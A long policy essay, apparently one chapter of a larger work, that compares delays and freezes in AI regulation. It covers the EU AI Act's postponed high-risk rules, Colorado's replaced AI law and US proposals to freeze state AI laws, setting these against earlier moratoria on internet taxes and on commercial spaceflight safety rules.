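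The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on the most harmful practices began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, were to come last. The Act defines two groups of these systems: listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

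On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. But on 19 November the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed one, mainly for high-risk systems.

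Under the Commission's version, the high-risk rules would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other help were available, and by fixed final dates even if they weren't. This tied the length of the delay to the reason for it, but companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission announced it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, kept only the final dates.

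### The old and new dates

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable as follows:

| Duties | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
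| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The company heads got 16 of the 24 months they wanted for the listed uses, 12 for products and none for general-purpose models. The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by adding the prohibition in the last row.

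The votes came very late, on 16 June in Parliament and 29 June in the Council. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies had to prepare for a deadline that was still legally binding but would probably be postponed.

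### Missing standards and the people left waiting

The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into detailed steps. Once the EU has published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the matching duty.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. Some of the national governments that approved postponing the rules had contributed to the delay by being slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies.

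Companies could comply despite the shortage of standards, because standards are optional and a company can show in other ways that it meets the law. Those other ways cost more and leave the company less sure that a regulator will agree, which is a bigger problem for a small firm than for one with a large legal department.

Others objected that people would stay unprotected in the meantime. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported that 127 civil society groups, trade unions and other organisations had urged the Commission to halt its plans. It also cited a warning from Finance Watch, a campaign group on financial regulation, that someone refused a loan by a biased model might have no recourse and not even know about the decision. This is slightly overstated, because EU data protection law has restricted decisions made entirely by computer since 2018, and in 2023 the EU's Court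 of Justice applied that restriction to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. But that law does not require developers to test a system for bias before selling it, as the AI Act will.

The delay was also unfair to companies that had paid to comply by August 2026, because they then had to compete with companies that had not. ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus* points out that the change moves the deadline "but not the destination", so most of their compliance work should still be useful. The delay may do more harm later, because companies that have seen one deadline move will be tempted to wait for the next one to move too.

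Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the change from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU only gave itself more time, so companies will face the same excessive duties in 2027.

### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a private retailer in Lyon uses a vendor's software to rank CVs and a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. The European Commission's *AI Act* names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The main duties of the retailer and the vendor would start on these dates:

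| Duty | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer does not use AI to read emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| The retailer ensures that its staff know enough about AI | 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 it must only take steps to support their learning |
| Applicants learn that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The vendor manages the software's risks, checks its data for bias and documents how it works | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
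| The retailer has a competent person oversee the software and keeps its logs for at least six months | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The retailer tells applicants and staff representatives about the software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Suppose the software gives an applicant a low score in March 2027 and the retailer rejects her. Under the old timetable, the retailer would have had to tell her that it used high-risk AI, and she could have asked what part the software played. Under the new timetable, the AI Act does not yet require the retailer to tell her. Her right to an explanation still starts on its original date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. She could still sue for discrimination if she learned that she had grounds to.

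The retailer could have told the applicant with a sentence in the job advertisement, which would not have required a technical standard. Lawmakers could have let the duties to inform people take effect on schedule and postponed only the duties for which companies needed more detailed instructions, such as the vendor's risk management.

The delay could also become permanent for some software. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose the vendor first sells a new version in March 2027. Under the old dates, the rules would have covered it from the first sale. Now the vendor can keep selling identical copies after December 2027, and neither the vendor nor the retailer has to meet the high-risk duties for them. Many vendors will lose this exemption because they update their software often, but it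 gives them a reason not to change an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, was the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems on grounds such as race or sex. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) lists education, employment, financial services, healthcare and housing among the fields the law covered. Developers and users of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Employers would also have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

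Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite having reservations, and then urged legislators to revise it. The start date moved twice, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts:

1. The 2024 law was to take effect in February 2026.
2. In August 2025, after failing to agree on amendments, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.
3. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

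On 9 April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* gives two main objections, both based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection: the law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

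The replacement omits the diversity exemption and the earlier requirement for bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements are mostly about openness. Companies must document automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, tell people about them and respect certain consumer rights. The lawsuit probably made legislators more willing to make concessions, but it cannot fully explain the change, since Polis had wanted changes for two years.

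The new law's start is also uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the suit was continuing and enforcement was suspended. The state attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and kept the January date.

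At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules appear (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). That would delay them until late 2027 or beyond, nearly two years after the original date. EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules instead.

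### Duties that apply before the fines

A government can delay penalties without postponing companies' duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Companies must still follow the law during this grace period, and officials can find out which duties are unclear before they fine anyone. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000).

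The EU did much the same with the part of the Act that the company heads failed to postpone, the rules for general-purpose models. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

A grace period works best for companies that intend to obey the law but may make mistakes, and it does little about those that would ignore the law until they were fined. In the Lyon example, a careful retailer would have started telling applicants about its software in August 2026, while a careless one might have waited. Some applicants would still have been better off than under a full postponement, which excuses both retailers.

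Colorado's attorney general has made a looser commitment to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general or define those words. The objection is fair, and consumers have reason to share it because they cannot tell when the leniency will end. A written grace period with an end date would be clearer for both companies and consumers.

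### What Europe did with the extra time

By October 2026 the standards bodies had finished one of the standards for high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, meaning the provider's internal procedures for developing, checking and documenting AI. The presumption of compliance became available on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the reference to the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Standards on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity were still in development.

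Under the original plan, companies would have had all the standards about 15 months before the first high-risk duties applied. To give them the same amount of time before the new start date of December 2027, the standards bodies would have had to finish by early September 2026. Companies will therefore have less time with most of the standards than lawmakers first intended, despite the 16-month delay. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

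Guidance is further along, though the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, as Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes. It published a draft on 19 May and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). In November it released a draft form for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk AI must complete before they start using it. People can comment on the form until 15 January 2027, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

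Lawmakers also used the delay to reduce some duties. They softened the staff training requirement and exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission has to add similar safety requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028, so machinery makers may end up with much the same duties under that law.

The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with existing product safety law, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their sale. This could leave companies only three months to apply the monitoring guidance before the December deadline. If the remaining standards are late again, the high-risk rules will start without them unless Parliament and the Council vote for another delay.

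## Judging a pause on regulators

The European Union gave its postponed rules a new start date, but the freezes Congress considered in 2025 did not require anyone to write new rules. Supporters of the freezes said legislators knew too little about AI to regulate it well. People who want to pause AI development similarly argue that companies know too little about their models to keep building stronger ones.

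### The argument for holding off

Two days before the House freeze became public, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a detailed proposal in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025). They suggest that Congress set a national standard that overrides state law. If that proved too hard at first, Congress could declare a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules while experts studied which problems needed attention.

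They worry most about conflicting rules and describe AI companies searching for different auditors in different states, each using different measures. They also object to vague terms such as "reasonable care", which courts in each state would have to interpret. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that OpenAI could hardly comply with "50 different sets of regulation".

Such costs burden small firms most, because a start-up needs much the same legal advice as a large company and has less revenue to pay for it. Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the 2026 House bills, called fifty sets of state rules "an enormous barrier to entry for innovation". Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, gave a similar warning when he signed his state's AI Act. *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, a fact sheet from the start-up lobby American Innovators Network, adds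 that complying with even one state's law can keep a new company out of the market.

Frazier and Thierer also fear that early state laws could have "irreversible consequences". Once companies have designed their products around a rule and officials have jobs enforcing it, both have reasons to keep it. Finally, they argue that a tangle of state rules would help China catch up. Thierer (2025) repeated that warning to a House subcommittee in September.

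The argument is strongest for rules on how companies train models, because the strictest state could end up setting those rules for the whole country. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) think a general freeze is unnecessary, but they agree that model development is the best subject for a federal rule. Model development is a national industry, and the federal government knows more than the states about risks such as biological weapons.

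### What state rules have cost so far

Neither *1,000 AI Bills* nor the American Innovators Network gives a figure for compliance costs. Frazier and Thierer rely instead on the number of bills, which measures what legislators propose, not what companies must do. New York University's Center on Tech Policy, cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, counted 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-made child abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research. A company could obey most of these laws at once without much trouble.

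By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier developers. Bullock describes the three laws' transparency rules as substantially identical, and mentions an audit requirement only in Illinois. The clash between auditors that Frazier and Thierer predicted had therefore not happened, though it could if more states adopted their own versions of Illinois's requirement.

These laws hardly affect small firms. At the chip speed assumed above for hidden data centres, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would keep 95,000 H100 chips busy for a month, and a company that can afford that much computing can also afford legal advice.

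Laws on the use of AI better illustrate the burden on small firms, because a small employer or software vendor may have to follow them. Measuring that burden would require comparing what such firms spend under one state's law with what they spend under several, and subtracting what they already spend to comply with ordinary discrimination law.

States have also undone premature rules fairly easily. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, the governors of California and Virginia vetoed broad AI bills, and Texas narrowed one before passing it. Congress can act quickly too. In 2016 it overrode Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food less than a month after that law took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually done best when it stepped in after conflicting laws started to multiply but before they were well established. American carmakers, for instance,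 asked for national emissions standards in the 1960s only after New York and Pennsylvania began to consider following California.

The argument about China needs evidence that state laws slow American developers noticeably, and Frazier and Thierer offer none. California's law on frontier developers has been in effect since January 2026, and Anthropic's progress sped up that year by METR's estimate. But the law requires little of companies, so this doesn't show how a stricter law would affect them. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator accuses Frazier and Thierer of exaggerating the downsides of regulation and minimising the downsides of having none.

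### What people lose while the rules wait

Like Haykel, the digital rights group EFF objected that the House freeze would have kept states from regulating AI even if Congress did nothing. Alvarez (2025) agrees in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* and adds that ten years is far too long for this technology. A ten-year freeze adopted in 2015 would have begun before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and ended more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

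Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, reply that the moratorium would not create a legal vacuum, because laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI and Congress could pass new ones at any time. They advise states to write rules that do not single out AI. For example, a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending".

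A state that took this advice would probably have violated the House freeze, which covered automated decision systems as well as AI. A law that also applied to human loan officers would have been safer. The House text would also have stopped states from enforcing laws already in effect, though the American Innovators Network says a pause would spare them.

General laws also leave gaps. A person usually has to suffer harm, notice it and sue before these laws help. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a victim of discrimination can sue the employer or landlord more easily than the company that supplied the software. General laws also give a developer little reason to tell anyone that a model has escaped from its test environment if nobody has been hurt yet.

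A freeze would also stop states from learning by trying. Alvarez contrasts Utah, which relaxes rules for companies while officials watch the results, with Colorado and California, which have imposed broader duties. Other states and Congress can compare the outcomes. Similarly, federal law let California set stricter car emissions limits than the national ones, and more than a dozen states adopted them.

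Frazier and Thierer answer that states could still experiment with laws that treat all technologies alike, and that a national market needs some limits on state rules. This answer is good for model training, where one state's experiment affects everyone, but much weaker for uses of AI. Illinois's rules on hiring software mostly affect people who apply for jobs in Illinois, so other states can watch the results with little effect on their own residents.

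Congress may also lack the power to freeze state laws without making a federal rule. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress can bar state laws on a subject only as part of a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Omer Tene, a lawyer at Goodwin, told Bracy that the House freeze was in tension with *Murphy*. Supporters of a freeze could reply that the Court accepted the 1978 airline law, which it read as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules on prices and routes. Congress could try to give AI developers a similar right.

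Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has typically put a federal rule in their place. Frazier and Thierer point to exceptions and offer two earlier moratoria, both meant to be temporary, as models for AI. One stopped states from taxing internet access, and the other still stops a federal agency from setting safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft.

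### Internet taxes, 1998 to 2016

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in October 1998. For three years, no state or city could introduce a tax on internet access, or tax an online purchase more heavily than the same purchase in a shop. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue. *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, traces eight extensions before the ban became permanent:

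| Law passed | New end date | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 | To keep taxes from hindering online trade while a commission studied them |
| November 2001 | 1 November 2003 | A plain renewal, weeks after the ban had lapsed |
| December 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Some states had begun to tax a newer kind of connection, DSL, so Congress added it to the ban |
| October 2007 | 1 November 2014 | A middle course between a permanent ban and none |
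| September 2014 | 11 December 2014 | Part of a bill to fund the government |
| December 2014 | 1 October 2015 | The same |
| September 2015 | 11 December 2015 | The same |
| December 2015 | 22 December 2015 | The same |
| December 2015 | 1 October 2016 | The same |
| February 2016 | None | Made permanent in a law on trade |

Before the 2007 extension, members of Congress spent months debating whether to renew the ban, make it permanent or let it end, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). The five later extensions were short clauses in spending bills that had to pass to keep the government open, so Congress had little chance to decide on the tax separately.

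Congress did use some of the time for study. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. The 2004 law ordered research on lost revenue and on the spread of broadband, and the Government Accountability Office published two reports in 2006. None of this led to a national system for taxing internet access. Many supporters of the ban did not want one, so from their point of view the moratorium succeeded.

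The best-known estimate of what the ban on taxing internet access costs state and local governments is $6.5 billion a year in lost revenue. The Congressional Research Service takes this figure from *Congress Should End*, a 2014 Center on Budget and Policy Priorities paper in which Michael Mazerov argued against renewing the ban. The estimate assumes that every state and city would have applied its sales tax to internet access. That is unlikely, since several of the states that could still tax it had chosen to stop. The seven that continued collected a total of $563 million a year. The ban's benefits are also hard to see, since only about 6% of people who did not use the internet gave its cost as their reason.

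This precedent has two weaknesses as a model for AI. Alvarez notes that the tax ban covered one clearly defined activity, whereas the AI freeze would have reached into hiring, health care, housing and elections. Also, a country can do without a tax on internet access indefinitely because governments can raise the money in other ways, but they have no substitute for regulation that protects people from a dangerous model.

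### Spacecraft passengers, 2004 to 2028

In December 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from proposing safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. The FAA could still license launches, protect people on the ground, and regulate crew training. It could also write rules for those on board after a death, a serious injury, or a very dangerous flight. Passengers must receive a written warning that the government has not certified the vehicle.

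*Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that this "learning period" was meant to let companies develop without burdensome oversight. Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares it to the early years of commercial aviation, when companies improved their aircraft quickly and regulators stepped in only after some operators ignored the industry's standards. Congress has extended the period repeatedly:

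| Law passed | New end date | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 2012 | To let a new industry develop |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Part of a general aviation law, while companies were still not flying paying passengers to space |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | To give companies time to write voluntary standards, with progress reports to Congress |
| Autumn 2023 | 1 January 2024 | A stopgap in a spending law |
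| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | A stopgap in an aviation law |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | The same |
| Spring 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Part of a general aviation law |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Part of the yearly defence law, after companies said the industry was not ready |

Congress has extended the restriction from eight years to 23. It moved the end date three times in 2024 alone (Congressional Research Service, 2024; SpaceNews). The FAA's *Human Space Flight* still calls the restriction a "moratorium".

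The FAA used the time better than the companies did. It published recommended practices, proposed ways to judge whether the industry was ready for regulation, and set up a committee in April 2023 to advise on future rules. That year it told Congress that the United States was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium". The committee that represents the companies disagreed, saying flights would first have to become routine, "which could take decades".

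In 2023 the research institute RAND published an independent study, ordered by Congress, that recommended letting the restriction expire. The main reason for the 2015 extension was to help the industry develop voluntary standards, but RAND did not find that the moratorium had done so. The FAA thought the absence of regulation might even have slowed that work, since companies had no legal requirements to write standards for. RAND also criticised the FAA for setting no targets that would show when the industry was ready. Without such targets, a moratorium that lasts until an industry is "mature" can go on indefinitely.

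The delay has done little visible harm. By May 2025 no passenger had died on an American commercial spacecraft. One crew member died in a test flight in 2014, the only fatal failure in 36 suborbital launches. The FAA could have written new rules after that crash but chose not to, and the accident investigators did not recommend any. But there have been too few flights to show that passengers are safe, and one failure in 36 is thousands of times the accident rate of airlines.

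The rules will not be ready when the moratorium ends in 2028. The FAA cannot propose any before then, and its 2023 plan allowed about three and a half years between the committee's advice and a finished rule. Congress could have avoided this gap by letting the agency propose rules during the moratorium and forbidding only their enforcement.

Space passengers also differ from most people affected by AI because they choose the risk and sign a form that describes it. A job applicant may not know that the employer used a program to reject them, and the victims of a catastrophe would have had no choice.

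Two cases are a small sample, and Frazier and Thierer, who support a freeze, chose them because they thought the policies had worked. Even so, in neither case did the restriction end for good when Congress first said it would. Anyone who promises that a freeze on AI rules will be temporary should explain what would make Congress act differently this time.

### Developer pauses and regulatory pauses compared

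The five questions get quite different answers for the two kinds of moratorium:

| | Developer pause | Regulatory pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training, research on or release of stronger models | Making or enforcing rules on AI |
| Who is bound? | Companies and state laboratories, often in rival countries | States or agencies within one country |
| How would anyone see and answer a breach? | Inspectors, chip records and whistleblowers might reveal it, and governments would have to agree on a penalty | The law is public, and a company can ask a court to block it |
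| What is the time for? | Safety research and preparing laws | Studying the problem and perhaps writing a national rule |
| What ends the stop? | A date, or a finding about safety that experts may dispute | A date, which legislators can move |

Both sides argue from uncertainty, and Gan's test for a developer pause can be adapted to judge either argument. A pause is worthwhile if what people learn during it prevents more harm later than occurs in the meantime. By that test, a regulatory pause looks better when the technology changes slowly, because officials have time to study it before much goes wrong. It looks worse when models improve every few months, because the danger grows while officials study them and the findings soon go out of date. A regulatory pause would be much safer if developers were also pausing.

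A broad freeze also makes it harder for legislators to learn which AI systems cause harm. They learn this partly from incident reports and audits, and the laws that require these would be among the first suspended. A moratorium meant to give legislators time to learn would keep reporting duties in place and suspend only the rules on how companies build or use AI. The FAA kept licensing launches during its moratorium, so it still knew which operators were flying and when they crashed.

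The two kinds of moratorium also put the risk of waiting on different people. In a developer pause, companies and their investors lose income, and patients may wait longer for a cure. In a regulatory pause, the public bears the risk of harm that a rule would have prevented, while developers keep earning. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although that may take years and some firms may have closed by then, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe from an AI system that has escaped human control. People who think such a catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably care more about the lost firms.

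A regulatory pause is much easier to verify than a pause on AI development, so a government could adopt one tomorrow and know that it was working. Ease of enforcement may be one reason Congress has seriously considered freezing state AI laws but has never come close to freezing AI development, though it has no bearing on which freeze would do more good.

Developers will press for a developer pause to end on time or early and for a regulatory pause to be renewed, because they gain from both outcomes. The people who would benefit from rules are numerous and mostly unorganised, whereas the space companies on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously supported their learning period. A regulatory pause is therefore likely to last longer than its sponsors promise, and a developer pause is likely to end sooner.

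However, a company in the lead might welcome a developer pause that kept its rivals behind, and not all large developers want to stop states from regulating AI. Jung (2026), who favours overriding state laws, reports with regret in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Anthropic wants courts to read any such override narrowly.

Legislators could offset these pressures through the terms for renewal. They could have a regulatory pause expire unless the government has published draft rules and legislators renew the pause in a separate vote, not through a clause in a spending bill. A developer pause needs the opposite default, continuing until an independent body finds that the companies have met the conditions for ending it.

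### Who could still order a developer to stop

A freeze on regulators can prevent some of them from ordering a developer pause. Suppose California, where many of the leading developers work, found in 2027 that a company was training a model it could not control. The state could pass a law halting such training, but under the House text of 2025 it could not have enforced that law until 2035. The freeze would also have blocked a bill New York was considering in 2025, which would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable" risk of deadly incidents.

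A state halt would have limited effect, because the company could move its training to Texas and its competitors abroad would be unaffected. But states can act when the federal government doesn't. The House freeze did not restrict federal powers, so the Commerce Department could still have forced a company to withdraw a model, as it did in June 2026. That order, however, had a weak legal basis and did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

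A freeze on state AI laws that comes with federal duties for developers is an improvement only if one of those duties is to stop when ordered. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 included decisions about whether a model is safe enough to deploy in its freeze, so a state law that stopped developers whose models failed a safety test would have been void for three years. The draft required federal audits, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate. The government could have fined a company for refusing an audit, but it might have had no power to make the company act on the result.

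The July version of the FRONTIER Act fills this gap with suspension orders. In September a group of senators discussed a bill that would fill part of it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Companies could challenge a decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. If the government could block only releases, a company could keep using a blocked model to build the next one.

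Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. ARI (2026) and other groups had meanwhile written to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules.

Even a good federal power to stop developers works only if officials are willing to use it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of warnings about AI safety. If Congress lets only his department halt dangerous projects, and not the states, his doubts could prevent anyone from halting one. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a state order a halt of a few days while the department decides. The department would then have to extend or cancel the order and publish its reasons.
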